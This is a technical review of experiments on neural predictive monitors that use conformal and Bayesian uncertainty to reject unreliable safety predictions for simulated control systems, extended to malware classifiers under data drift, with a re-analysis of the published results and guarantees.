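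The calibration cases also have to resemble the cases the predictor meets in operation. If hard states become three times as common, the accepted-error rate can nearly triple even if the predictor and threshold stay the same. Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. That relation is fixed for a deterministic pendulum with unchanged physics, so the extension could apply, but engineers would need a good estimate of how the mix had changed. If the rod became heavier or its hinge wore out, the same state could lead to a different outcome, and no reweighting of old cases would restore the guarantee.

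## What experiments on safety monitors found

Nearly all published tests of accept-or-reject rules on neural predictive monitors seem to come from one research group. The largest is the 2021 study by Bortolussi and colleagues, which also produced the pendulum results. It compares the conformal version of the monitor with two Bayesian versions, one using variational inference and the other using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

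### Six simulated systems

In each system, the network predicts whether a particular failure can happen within a fixed time:

- **Inverted pendulum** (2 variables): the rod passes 45 degrees.
- **Spiking neuron** (2): the voltage of a model nerve cell drops below its resting range.
- **Water tanks** (3): the level in any of three connected tanks leaves its safe range.
- **Cruise controller** (4): the car falls 1 metre per second or more below its set speed.
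- **Artificial pancreas** (6): blood glucose falls to 3.9 mmol/L or lower.
- **Helicopter** (29): the altitude reaches zero.

The set-up was the same as for the pendulum, with five runs, 10,000 test states and 20,000 labelled states for training and validation (100,000 for the helicopter). Each cell below gives the averages for the conformal, variational and Monte Carlo versions, in that order.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Detection rate (%) | Rejection rate (%) |
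|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverted pendulum | 99.55 / 99.72 / 99.03 | 100 / 83.81 / 96.70 | 5.37 / 1.46 / 9.68 |
| Spiking neuron | 99.79 / 98.47 / 98.69 | 100 / 85.76 / 99.24 | 3.95 / 6.04 / 21.84 |
| Water tanks | 99.81 / 99.58 / 98.13 | 100 / 74.92 / 93.30 | 4.40 / 1.06 / 6.56 |
| Cruise controller | 99.88 / 99.25 / 98.16 | 100 / 91.15 / 98.04 | 3.63 / 3.67 / 7.75 |
| Artificial pancreas | 99.64 / 99.30 / 98.35 | 100 / 97.17 / 96.73 | 4.97 / 5.36 / 9.34 |
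| Helicopter | 99.43 / 97.37 / 97.66 | 97.21 / 84.24 / 91.60 | 6.12 / 13.55 / 16.03 |
| Average | 99.7 / 98.9 / 98.3 | 99.5 / 86.2 / 95.9 | 4.7 / 5.2 / 11.9 |

In the paper's text, the Monte Carlo version has an average detection rate of 95.3% and an average rejection rate of 9.9%. Those averages exclude the spiking neuron, where this version rejected more than a fifth of predictions. Three of the variational monitors' detection rates are below 85%, although the text gives that as the minimum for the Bayesian monitors.

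The group's 2019 experiment tested only the conformal version, on every system except the pendulum. Its rules rejected between 3.46% and 9.88% of predictions and missed, on average, 2 of the 208 errors that the five networks made in 50,000 test predictions.

### Did the conformal version win on every measure?

Bortolussi and colleagues conclude that the conformal version beats the Bayesian ones "on all relevant metrics". It did so on average, and it had the highest detection rate on each of the six systems. But the variational version was more accurate on the pendulum and rejected fewer predictions on both the pendulum and the water tanks.

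Which pendulum monitor is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless rejection. In 10,000 predictions, the conformal version made about 492 needless rejections and missed no errors, while the variational version made about 123 and missed four or five. The conformal version is therefore better only if a missed error is at least 80 times as bad as a needless rejection. For the water tanks, the threshold is about 33 times. Both ratios are rough because they depend on a handful of missed errors.

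The paper also ranks variational inference ahead of Monte Carlo, but the table only partly supports this. Variational inference rejected fewer predictions on all six systems, but Monte Carlo caught a larger share of errors on five of them. The published figures give only one threshold for each version, so they don't show whether a stricter variational rule would have caught as many errors as Monte Carlo with fewer rejections.

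### Predictor, measure and rule all changed at once

The conformal version predicts with an ordinary network and uses a support vector classifier to accept or reject each prediction based on its confidence and credibility. The Bayesian versions predict with the average of 100 sampled networks and use a Gaussian process to accept or reject each prediction based on the mean and variance of those networks' outputs. A difference in the results could therefore come from the predictor, the uncertainty measures, or the method that learns the rule.

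The predictor alone accounts for much of it. The next table gives the approximate number of errors per 10,000 accepted predictions, calculated from the averages above. The first column of figures is for the ordinary network with no rejection rule.

| System | Ordinary network, no rule | Conformal | Variational | Monte Carlo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverted pendulum | 45 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Spiking neuron | 21 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
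| Water tanks | 19 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Cruise controller | 12 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Artificial pancreas | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Helicopter | 57 | 2 | 48 | 23 |

On the spiking neuron, the variational monitor rejected 6% of its predictions and still let through slightly more errors than the ordinary network made with every prediction accepted. On the helicopter, the variational monitor rejected 13.6% of predictions and was only slightly more reliable than the ordinary network without a rule.

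The accuracy of the Bayesian networks also varied a lot between experiments. When Bortolussi and colleagues compared several types of predictor before the main test, the variational network was more accurate on the helicopter than the ordinary network (99.32% against 98.33%). In the main test, it was less accurate (97.37% against 99.43%). The Monte Carlo network's accuracy on the cruise controller fell from 99.88% in the first comparison to 98.16% in the main test. Training settings or chance could explain these changes, and neither has much to do with how well variance detects errors.

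Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian versions did worse because they combine several approximations. The posterior is approximate, the mean and variance discard some of the information in the sampled networks, and the Gaussian process adds a third approximation. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot show which of these approximations matters. With two classes, confidence and credibility rank predictions in the same order as the softmax output, so the conformal version is in effect a rule on the ordinary network's probabilities, and the experiment is not evidence for conformal prediction as such.

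A better experiment would test every combination of predictor, uncertainty measure and rule. Engineers can compute confidence and credibility from the average output of the sampled networks, since conformal prediction works with any predictor. They can also use the variance of the sampled networks to decide whether to trust the ordinary network. Three predictors, two measures and two rules give twelve combinations to compare with a plain softmax threshold. Each combination should reject the same share of the same test states, say 1%, 2% and 5%, so that only the number of accepted errors differs. Comparing two combinations that share a predictor and a rule would then show what the measure contributes.

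The test would also need more errors than the pendulum's 45. A simulator could cheaply label 100,000 states, which would contain about 450.

### Run times

The conformal version took 1.4 to 4.0 milliseconds to make a prediction and decide whether to accept it. The Bayesian versions took 7.9 to 14.5 milliseconds with Monte Carlo and 13 to 31 with variational inference. Both ran 100 networks per prediction, so the gap between them may come from the software, since Bortolussi and colleagues wrote one with the Pyro library and the other with Edward.

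All three versions ran slowest on the helicopter, probably because its validation set is larger, with about 30,000 states instead of 6,000. For each prediction, the conformal version searches the scores of these states, and a Gaussian process normally compares the new case with its training examples. More validation data can therefore make a monitor slower to run.

For the helicopter, initial training took 6.5 minutes with the conformal monitor, about two hours with Monte Carlo and more than three with variational inference. For the other systems, every version trained in about 15 minutes or less.

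### Retraining on rejected states

Machine-learning researchers use the term "active learning" for retraining on cases chosen because the model is unsure about them. In the monitor, the rejection rule chooses the states. The basic procedure has four steps, all before the system goes into operation:

1. Sample a large pool of unlabelled states and run the monitor on them.
2. Keep the states whose predictions the rule rejects, and have the oracle label them.
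3. Divide these states between the training set and the calibration set in the original proportion, 70 to 30.
4. Retrain the network, recompute the uncertainty values and learn a new rule.

The conformal version first needs an extra phase to stabilise its credibility values. The engineers take rejected states from a separate pool, label them with the oracle, and temporarily add them to the calibration set. They then learn a refined rule from the enlarged set and use it to choose the states in step 2. The network does not change during this phase.

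The sample sizes in the 2019 paper show that the extra phase cut rejections by about half to two-thirds across the five systems, before any retraining of the network. For the spiking neuron, the initial rule rejected 5.7% of states, and the refined rule rejected 2.9% (5,748 from a pool of 200,000). For the cruise controller, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.1%.

### Selected states against random ones

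As a control, Bortolussi and colleagues retrained each monitor with the same number of randomly sampled states. The table shows the 2019 results, averaged over five runs. Each cell in the last two columns gives the values before retraining, after retraining with random states, and after retraining with selected states.

| System | States added | Errors in 10,000 predictions | Rejection rate (%) |
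|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spiking neuron | 5,748 | 41.8 / 29.0 / 8.2 | 5.68 / 3.91 / 1.16 |
| Artificial pancreas | 6,082 | 51.2 / 42.8 / 10.8 | 6.23 / 5.94 / 1.02 |
| Helicopter | 22,015 | 82.0 / 58.2 / 22.8 | 9.88 / 7.21 / 2.74 |
| Water tanks | 4,130 | 18.2 / 18.8 / 3.8 | 5.97 / 4.43 / 0.70 |
| Cruise controller | 2,281 | 15.2 / 12.0 / 3.8 | 3.46 / 5.15 / 0.51 |

Selected states reduced the number of errors by 72% to 80%. Random states reduced it by less than a third, and not at all on the water tanks. The new rules still caught nearly every error, missing an average of 1.4 out of 49.4 across the five systems.

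The comparison somewhat favors the selected states, because both approaches added the same number of states but did not use the same number of labels. The extra phase also uses the oracle, and the procedure then discards those labels. For the spiking neuron, this phase would have taken about 5,700 labels on top of the 5,748 that went into the data sets. The selected approach used 2 to 2.5 times as many labels in total as the random one. Doubling the number of random states would probably not have closed such a large gap, but a fair test would have included the additional states.

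For the helicopter, retraining with selected states cut the predictor's missed violations from 33.2 to 11.6 per 10,000 predictions. But the new rule accepted 1.2 missed violations on average, up from 0.2 under the initial rule. The monitor as a whole may therefore have let slightly more dangerous states through, although the numbers are too small to be sure. Engineers who retrain a monitor should check how many missed violations it accepts, as well as its overall error rate.

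The 2021 paper repeats the comparison with a single run per system. The conformal version's rejection rates fell from 3.46–6.75% to 0.51–4.52% with selected states, but were 4.43–6.07% with random states. At most three of the six results appear to be new. The rates for the pendulum and the artificial pancreas are identical, which suggests a copying error, and those for the cruise controller and the water tanks match the five-run averages from 2019 almost exactly.

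### Retraining the Bayesian versions

*Bayesian neural predictive monitoring* gives the corresponding single-run results for the two Bayesian versions. These are the averages over all six systems:

| Version | Retraining | Accuracy (%) | Detection rate (%) | Rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Variational | None | 99.0 | 88.7 | 5.8 |
| Variational | Random states | 99.2 | 89.5 | 8.5 |
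| Variational | Selected states | 99.3 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Monte Carlo | None | 96.2 | 93.1 | 11.8 |
| Monte Carlo | Random states | 96.2 | 81.7 | 13.5 |
| Monte Carlo | Selected states | 99.0 | 87.9 | 4.7 |

Selected states improved the variational version on all three measures. They also made the Monte Carlo version more accurate and much less likely to reject predictions, but its rule caught a smaller share of errors. The 2021 paper reports a detection rate of 91.7% for this case, which is the average over four systems and excludes the helicopter (73.0%) and the spiking neuron (87.4%).

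The worst result came from the Monte Carlo version on the water tanks, when Bortolussi and colleagues retrained it with added random states but kept the old tuning settings. Before retraining, the monitor accepted about 8 errors in 10,000 predictions. Afterwards it accepted about 386, even though it rejected more than twice as many predictions. With new settings for the same enlarged data set, it accepted about 5 and rejected only 3.6% of predictions, so the extra data helped once the settings were adjusted for them.

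The Monte Carlo results varied widely even without new data. In the single-run test, the initial pendulum network made 1,255 errors in 10,000 predictions, while the five runs in the main comparison averaged 97 errors.

### Why selected states void the conformal guarantee

The 2019 and 2021 papers say that active learning preserves the soundness of conformal prediction because the states added to the training and calibration sets come from the same distribution. But the guarantee requires the calibration states to match the distribution of states seen in operation, not the training distribution, and adding difficult states to the calibration set breaks that match.

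Suppose, for example, that 60 of 6,000 random calibration states, or 1%, have a nonconformity score above some value. The engineers then add 1,800 selected states, of which 360 score above that value. This raises the share to 420 of 7,800, or 5.4%. A label with exactly this score gets a p-value of about 5.4%, although only 1% of true labels in operation score that high. At an error level of 5%, the prediction region would include a label that it should have left out.

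In this example, the error is on the cautious side, because larger p-values make regions include more labels. If the retrained network instead becomes better on the selected states than on ordinary ones, the p-values can be too small, and regions would then leave out the true label more often than guaranteed.

Three of the group's members corrected the claim later in 2021. In their work on partial observability, Cairoli and colleagues write that the theoretical guarantees of conformal prediction "are lost" after active learning. In their experiments, on the five systems with complete figures, regions with a 95% target contained the true label 94.8% to 96.6% of the time before retraining and 96.6% to nearly 100% afterwards.

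The calibration set is a more likely cause of the increase than better predictions, the explanation Cairoli and colleagues give. On a model of two coupled oscillators, the share of regions that contained the true label rose from 95.7% to 98.0%, even though the network's accuracy fell from 99.19% to 99.10%. Most of the regions that missed the true label were empty before the increase. Difficult states in the calibration set raise the p-values, which puts labels back into empty regions whether or not the network has improved.

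Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping a separate calibration set of random states for the guarantee and using the selected states only to train the network and the rule.

### Partial and noisy observation

The experiments so far gave the monitor the exact state of the system. Real sensors measure only some variables, and with noise, so Cairoli and colleagues gave the monitor only a short series of noisy measurements. For the pendulum, it received a noisy value calculated from the rod's velocity and the cosine of its angle. Apart from the noise, this value is the same whether the rod leans left or right, if the angle from vertical and the velocity are the same, although in one case the rod is falling and in the other it is swinging back up.

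They tried two designs. The end-to-end design predicts safety directly from the measurements. The two-step design first uses one network to reconstruct the states and then another to classify them, and finally trains both together. Each had 50,000 training sequences, 8,500 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, all sampled independently. The cells give the accuracy, detection rate and rejection rate, in percent, for five of the six systems:

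| System | End-to-end | Two-step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inverted pendulum | 96.27 / 93.48 / 27.32 | 98.42 / 91.14 / 10.01 |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.19 / 100 / 5.75 | 99.68 / 100 / 3.51 |
| Water tanks | 98.93 / 95.51 / 7.45 | 98.93 / 96.26 / 10.46 |
| Enzyme reactions | 98.88 / 99.11 / 7.39 | 99.24 / 100 / 6.11 |
| Helicopter | 99.63 / 100 / 8.47 | 99.84 / 100 / 4.03 |

The two-step design was usually better than the end-to-end design, probably because its training also used the true states. Across all six systems, including the spiking neuron, it rejected about 9% of predictions on average, compared with 11% for the end-to-end design.

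These figures do not measure how much accuracy a monitor loses when it receives only part of the state. The two-step helicopter monitor received only the altitude, yet it was more accurate and rejected predictions less often than the 2021 monitor, which received every variable. But its networks were also larger and of a different type, and the tasks were not identical. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train the same kind of network on the same states with and without the missing variables.

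One round of active learning lowered the average rejection rates to about 8% and 6%. Cairoli and colleagues also report higher detection rates, but the table's results for five systems don't support this. With the end-to-end design, detection fell on three systems and rose on one. The pendulum's detection rate dropped from 93.5% to 87.9%.

In the 2021 comparison, Bortolussi and colleagues predicted that the Bayesian approach would do better with noise and missing variables. The partial-observation experiments used only conformal measures, so they did not test this prediction.

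### Several predictions at once

*Neural Predictive Monitoring for Collective Adaptive Systems* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) extends the conformal monitor to systems with several agents. The example system is a simulated bike-sharing network with 100 bikes and three, five or seven stations. One neural network predicts for every station whether it will soon be empty or full, and each station has its own p-values and rejection rule. Cairoli and colleagues tested a deterministic model, the same model without information about bikes in transit, and a random model with a third label, "risky".

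The results were worse than on the earlier systems. In the easiest case, three stations in the deterministic model, the network was 99.2% accurate, and the rules caught 88.9% of errors while rejecting 8.5% of predictions. With seven stations in the random model, accuracy fell to 95.4% and the rejection rate rose to 26.4%. If rejections at different stations were independent, at least one of the seven predictions would be rejected 88% of the time. This would be a problem for a system that needs all its predictions at once, though a bike-sharing company could handle each station separately.

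The study also tested enriching the calibration set and relearning the rules without retraining the network, much like the extra phase in active learning. Across the nine combinations of network and model, the average rejection rate fell from 15.6% to 12.8%, and the average detection rate from 89.8% to 88.0%. The paper's text gives larger changes that do not match its table.

With seven stations in the random model, this refinement avoided about 550 needless rejections per 10,000 predictions but missed 33 more errors. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error is less than about 17 times as bad as a needless rejection. This is a good reason to check the refined rule's detection rate in active learning too, before using the rule for more than selecting states.

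### Follow-ups from 2024 to 2026

No other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments. The 2021 comparison by Bortolussi and colleagues has 18 citations in Scopus, and the more recent papers on related monitors do not repeat it.

Much of the later work replaces the yes-or-no prediction with a number. A 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues describes monitors that predict robustness, which measures how far a system stays from violating a requirement. For the pendulum, this could be the smallest gap between the rod's angle and the 45-degree limit during the next 5 time units. Conformal prediction can put a lower bound on this gap, and the monitor can treat the state as safe if the bound is above zero. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses such a bound and adjusts it during operation. This kind of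 monitor avoids the shortage of examples because it does not need a separate rule learned from the predictor's errors.

*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) continues the work on conformal monitors. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), which is about monitors that use images, cites two of the group's papers.

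*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) comes closest to an independent test of the general idea. Its monitor predicts a future state of the aircraft from the last three measurements, compares that prediction with its nearest neighbors among stored examples, and converts the result into a conformal p-value. The monitor missed fewer violations than the chosen error level allowed. A score based on the predicted value of the safety-critical variable worked better than one based on its current value, which supports using forecasts. But the monitor uses the p-value itself as the alarm, so the experiment does not test a learned rule for rejecting a network's answers.

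The conformal results would be easy to replicate. Bortolussi and colleagues have published their code, and training the conformal monitor and its rule takes about three minutes with 20,000 labelled states.

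## When operating data differ from validation data

A rule's test results hold only for states like those tested. Bortolussi and colleagues define the best rule relative to a chosen distribution of states, which can be uniform over a bounded region or reflect how often the system visits each state. In operation, the states may follow a different distribution from the start or drift to one later. *ShiftGuard* points out that accuracy can change even on a new test set collected by nominally the same process.

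Four kinds of difference matter for a monitor, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| What differs | Pendulum example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the states | Consecutive states are nearly identical | Errors and rejections come in clusters, even if their averages stay the same |
| Mix of states | The rod spends more time near the boundary between safe and unsafe | Errors and rejections both become more common |
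| Quality of the readings | The angle sensor becomes noisier | Errors become more common, and usually rejections too |
| The system itself | The rod becomes heavier | Errors become more common, but the rejection rate may not change |

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs alone. A change in the relation between inputs and labels is usually called concept drift. A noisier sensor changes both the mix of inputs and their relation to the labels, because the same reading can now come from a wider range of true states.

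### Successive states of one trajectory

A monitor in operation receives successive states from the same trajectory. Their order matters, so they are not exchangeable, and the guarantee for conformal p-values no longer holds.

Cairoli and colleagues tested the effect in their work on partial observation. They simulated long trajectories and cut each one into 100 overlapping sequences of 32 steps. The training set came from 5,000 starting states, the calibration set from 850 and the test set from 1,000.

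The results were worst for the spiking neuron. On this model, the two-step monitor, which reconstructs the states before classifying them, was 90.4% accurate. Its rule caught 81.9% of the errors and rejected 26.6% of all predictions. Out of 10,000 predictions, 963 would be wrong, and the rule would accept 174 of these. It would also reject about 1,870 correct predictions. About 2.4% of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

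Dependence in time may not be the main cause. On independently sampled sequences, the two-step monitors rejected about 9% of predictions on average across six systems, but less than 7% on the five other than the spiking neuron. The spiking neuron monitor must therefore have rejected roughly a fifth of its predictions on these sequences too.

The other five systems allow a direct comparison. The middle columns give the two-step monitor's accuracy, detection rate and rejection rate, in percent. Coverage is the share of conformal regions that contained the true label, with a target of 95%.

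| System | Independent sequences | Sequences from trajectories | Coverage on trajectories (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverted pendulum | 98.42 / 91.14 / 10.01 | 91.47 / 98.01 / 30.81 | 95.23 |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.68 / 100 / 3.51 | 98.33 / 98.20 / 9.89 | 94.89 |
| Water tanks | 98.93 / 96.26 / 10.46 | 95.74 / 92.72 / 23.52 | 93.60 |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.24 / 100 / 6.11 | 99.26 / 100 / 5.37 | 95.78 |
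| Helicopter | 99.84 / 100 / 4.03 | 99.64 / 97.22 / 3.84 | 94.51 |

Rejection rates were two to three times as high on the first three systems and slightly lower on the other two. Cairoli and colleagues suggest that a network designed for sequences might do better, and that strongly correlated samples may cover the possible states poorly. The training design is consistent with poor coverage, since it used 5,000 starting states instead of 50,000 independent ones.

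They also trained and calibrated these monitors on trajectories. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when engineers learn a rule from independent states and then use it on a trajectory, which is probably the more common mistake.

Coverage stayed close to its target throughout, at 95.0% for the spiking neuron. Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic guarantees still hold in practice. However, coverage can be good even when the network or the rejection rule is poor. A region with both labels always contains the true one, so a bad network can reach 95% coverage if enough of its regions contain both. The rejection rule doesn't use these regions, so it can miss a fifth of the errors without affecting coverage. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) similarly notes that, under shift, the ranges given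 by models that predict quantities can become too wide to inform a decision, and a coverage guarantee is then of limited use.

The average also doesn't show how the misses are spread across trajectories. The calibration and test trajectories came from the same procedure, so average coverage over many trajectories should be near 95% even though the states within each one are related. That average could result from every trajectory having five misses in 100 sequences, or from 50 of the 1,000 trajectories consisting entirely of misses. A system in operation follows one trajectory at a time, so engineers need the results for each trajectory as well as the average.

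### Noisier sensors

Cairoli and colleagues also tested the trajectory monitors with a simulated sensor fault. For the water tanks, they raised the standard deviation of the measurement noise from 0.1 to 0.5 (variance from 0.01 to 0.25). The safe range of water levels is only 1 unit wide, so this was a severe fault. Accuracy and the detection rate fell, and the rejection rate rose. They published these results only as plots and describe them as preliminary.

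The rule rejected more predictions but caught a smaller share of the errors, probably because noise can make a difficult state look easy. If a tank's level is 5.45, just below the upper limit of 5.5, the faulty sensor could easily report 5.0, the middle of the safe range, where the network's uncertainty is likely to be low.

### The rejection rate as an alarm

Cairoli and colleagues suggest using a rise in the rejection rate to detect such faults. Barbero and colleagues recommend using the same signal to decide when to retrain malware detectors. The signal is useful because it needs no labels.

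Engineers have to decide how large a rise should set off the alarm. Suppose the pendulum monitor normally rejects 5.37% of predictions, and a program counts the rejections in every 1,000. If the predictions were independent, the count would have a mean of 53.7 and a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.0537 × 0.9463) ≈ 7.1.

A common control limit is three standard deviations above the mean. Here that limit is about 75 rejections, so the alarm would go off at 76 or more. At ten predictions a second, the program would check the count every 100 seconds and give a false alarm about once every 16 hours.

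This limit is too tight for a real trajectory because rejections come in clusters. A single slow pass near the boundary could produce 76. Treating each run of the system as one observation is safer. Suppose that in normal runs the share of rejected predictions averages 6%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs. The average over 25 runs has a standard deviation of 8/√25 = 1.6 points, so the limit is 6 + 3 × 1.6 = 10.8%. If a fault doubled the average to 12% and left the spread unchanged, about three in four checks would catch it. The drawback is that each check needs 25 runs.

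An alarm can occur while the monitor is still reliable if the system is visiting more difficult states, which the rule correctly rejects.

More seriously, the alarm can miss a predictor that is wrong but certain. If the pendulum's rod becomes heavier, the network still receives only the angle and velocity, so it gives each state the same output and uncertainty as before, although the true boundary between safe and unsafe states has moved. The rejection rate changes only if the rod starts to visit different states.

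Checking against the oracle won't reveal this error either if its simulator still uses the old weight. Engineers would have to compare predictions with actual outcomes. They can do this for accepted "safe" outputs by observing whether the rod passes 45 degrees within 5 time units. After a rejection, the backup controller takes over, so they can't observe what would have happened under the primary one.

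### Malware detectors

Tests of rejection under change are much longer in computer security than in the monitoring papers. Malware authors make money by avoiding detection, so they keep altering their programs, and new malware families appear that were absent from a classifier's training data.

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed using conformal measures to identify an aging classifier before it starts making consistently poor decisions. The method compares each new program with labelled examples of the class the classifier chose, and rejects a prediction whose credibility is below the threshold for that class. They tested it on detecting malicious Android apps and classifying Windows malware into families.

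Barbero and colleagues later found that the Android test had been too easy. It simulated change by combining two separate collections of apps, Drebin and Marvin. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test malware was 697, compared with an average of 190 in data where malware evolved naturally. The original method also retrained the classifier once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

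Their successor, Transcendent, needs far less computation. The inductive version uses a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours of processor time. The cross-conformal version trains ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and accepts a prediction by majority vote.

Barbero and colleagues tested it on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the first year and tested on the next 48 months. For each class, they searched for thresholds that gave the best F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The F1 score is

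F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious apps detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious apps missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the average over the 48 months:

| Version | Measure used for rejection | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Inductive | Credibility | 0.440 | 0.762 |
| Inductive | Credibility and confidence | 0.440 | 0.887 |
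| Inductive | Classifier's probability | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| Cross-conformal | Credibility | 0.483 | 0.950 |
| Cross-conformal | Credibility and confidence | 0.483 | 0.962 |
| Cross-conformal | Classifier's probability | 0.455 | 0.532 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in less than a year. With credibility thresholds, the inductive version kept the F1 score on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. Rejections rose slowly each year and averaged about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 that, by one estimate, an average company can label each day.

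For the inductive version, the F1 score among rejected apps was 0 in every month, from which Barbero and colleagues infer that the classifier would have misclassified all of them. The score doesn't establish this, because it ignores harmless apps that the classifier labels correctly and can be 0 even if the rule rejects thousands of them. At 26 rejections a day, the rule rejected about 38,000 apps in four years, but the whole data set contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 11,000 of the rejected apps were harmless. Rejecting a harmless app was needless unless the classifier had called it malicious.

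They also conclude that p-values work much better than probabilities for this purpose. But in the inductive version, both measures normally rise with an app's distance from the classifier's boundary and so rank the apps in each predicted class in the same order, as with two-class softmax. The large difference probably comes from how the search set the thresholds.

### Newer evidence from 2021 to 2024 apps

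Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran a broader comparison in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, testing sixteen combinations of classifier and uncertainty score on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Each month, they updated each classifier with labels for 400 new apps, chosen by uncertainty. The main results cover 30 months and are averaged over five repetitions. Cavallaro also worked on both earlier papers.

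Even with these updates, every classifier lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 a month. The 400 most uncertain apps each month contained only 17% to 31% of the errors, depending on the uncertainty score, while a random 400 would have contained about 12%. The DRMD classifier was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of predictions, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% across the methods.

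Rejection lowered F1 on accepted apps for nine of the sixteen combinations. This does not always mean that the accepted predictions became less accurate, because rejecting correctly detected malware also lowers F1. The effect depended heavily on which uncertainty score the rule used. For the same predictions from one classifier, HCC, F1 fell 13.3 points when the rule used softmax probability and rose 4.1 points when it used a score based on similar training examples.

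The four Transcendent combinations gained the most, 6 to 7 points, although Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's usual threshold search with one that needs no labels. But credibility did not stop the decline. For the inductive version with a neural network, the area under the ROC curve for error detection fell from 0.71 in the first six months to 0.59 in the last six, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give.

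The experiment also shows how a rejection alarm can fail. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues reset the threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This target was 11.7% of new apps on average. Thirteen of the sixteen combinations rejected less than that, and for twelve of them the shortfall grew over time, while the classifiers kept getting worse. An alarm for high rejection rates would not have gone off. Resetting the threshold also weakens the alarm, because the threshold rises with any gradual increase in uncertainty.

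The steady decline was specific to this data set. On three older ones, where the researchers tested five of the methods, the F1 score mostly stayed level or improved. But the uncertainty ranking could still get worse. In one test with 50 new labels a month, a neural network's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month while its ranking of errors fell from well above chance to slightly below it. Engineers tracking only accuracy would have missed this decline and thought the system was improving.

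All of these tests used apps that people had released without regard to the particular rejection rule. To defeat a rule, an attacker can also craft an input that makes the predictor both wrong and certain. A threshold on the predictor's own output offers little protection, because the same change can affect both the answer and its uncertainty. Guarantees based on exchangeability do not cover inputs that an attacker chooses in response to the system.

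### Remedies and their conditions

No remedy works for every change in the data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that any guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the problem or permission to abstain on some inputs. Some methods can also reject the whole new distribution. A monitor that did this would keep the system on the backup controller until engineers had retested the rule.

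**Reweighting the calibration set.** If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can give each calibration state a weight w(x), which is how common the state is in operation divided by how common it is in the calibration set. The p-value of a possible label y for a new state x becomes

p_y = [sum of w(x_i) over states with α_i ≥ α_y, plus w(x)] / [sum of all w(x_i), plus w(x)].

Suppose 300 of 6,000 calibration states, or 5%, lie near the boundary, but 15% of states in operation do. States near the boundary get a weight of 3, and the others get 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If 45 states near the boundary and 15 others have scores at least as high as α_y, the ordinary p-value is 61/6,001, or 1.0%. For a new state near the boundary, the weighted p-value is (135 + 13.4 + 3)/6,003, or 2.5%. At an error level of 2%, the ordinary region would exclude this label and the weighted region would include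 it.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that this weighting restores the conformal guarantee under covariate shift. The weights must be accurate, and the calibration set must include every kind of state that occurs in operation, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Reweighting does little to help a rule find errors, because it changes the p-values but hardly changes which predictions look most uncertain.

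In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) train a network normally, then continue training with a second goal that pushes its output towards equal probabilities on a chosen set of examples. To catch errors, they choose validation examples that the network misclassified. Across four data sets with shifted test data, this method did better than six others. It also ranked errors better than an ensemble of five networks on three of the four data sets.

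They found that a set about a tenth the size of the training set was sufficient. For the pendulum, that would be 1,400 misclassified states, but the validation set contains about 27. Engineers would also need different errors to train the rejection rule, because the network would have learned to be unsure about these.

Choi and colleagues instead use unlabelled examples from operation to catch unfamiliar inputs, because these examples are much easier to collect. Some of them will be familiar, but ordinary training partly cancels the push towards uncertainty on those. With two classes and the recommended setting, an ideal network would give the true label a probability of 5/6 on an input equally common in both sets, and 1/2 on an input that occurs only in the unlabelled set. A threshold between these probabilities could separate the two kinds of input. The method works only if the unlabelled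 set contains the kinds of unfamiliar input that the system will meet later.

**A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) built CADE to detect malware from previously unseen families. It measures how far an app lies from the center of each known class and treats a large distance as a sign of change. A detector like this can catch errors even when the classifier is certain, but only on unusual inputs. In the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, the 1% of apps that CADE scored as most typical had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the average. Such a detector would also miss errors caused by a heavier pendulum, because the pendulum's angles and velocities would look normal.

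**Periodic relabelling and relearning.** Of the remedies here, only new labels from the real system or an updated oracle can reveal a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Engineers need these labels for a random sample of accepted predictions as well as for the rejected ones.

Suppose the accepted-error rate is normally 0.05%, and engineers label 1,000 random accepted predictions each month. If they investigate whenever they find four or more errors, they will have a false alarm about once every 570 months. If the rate rises to 1%, they will notice it within the month 99% of the time. As in testing, they should draw the predictions from many separate runs.

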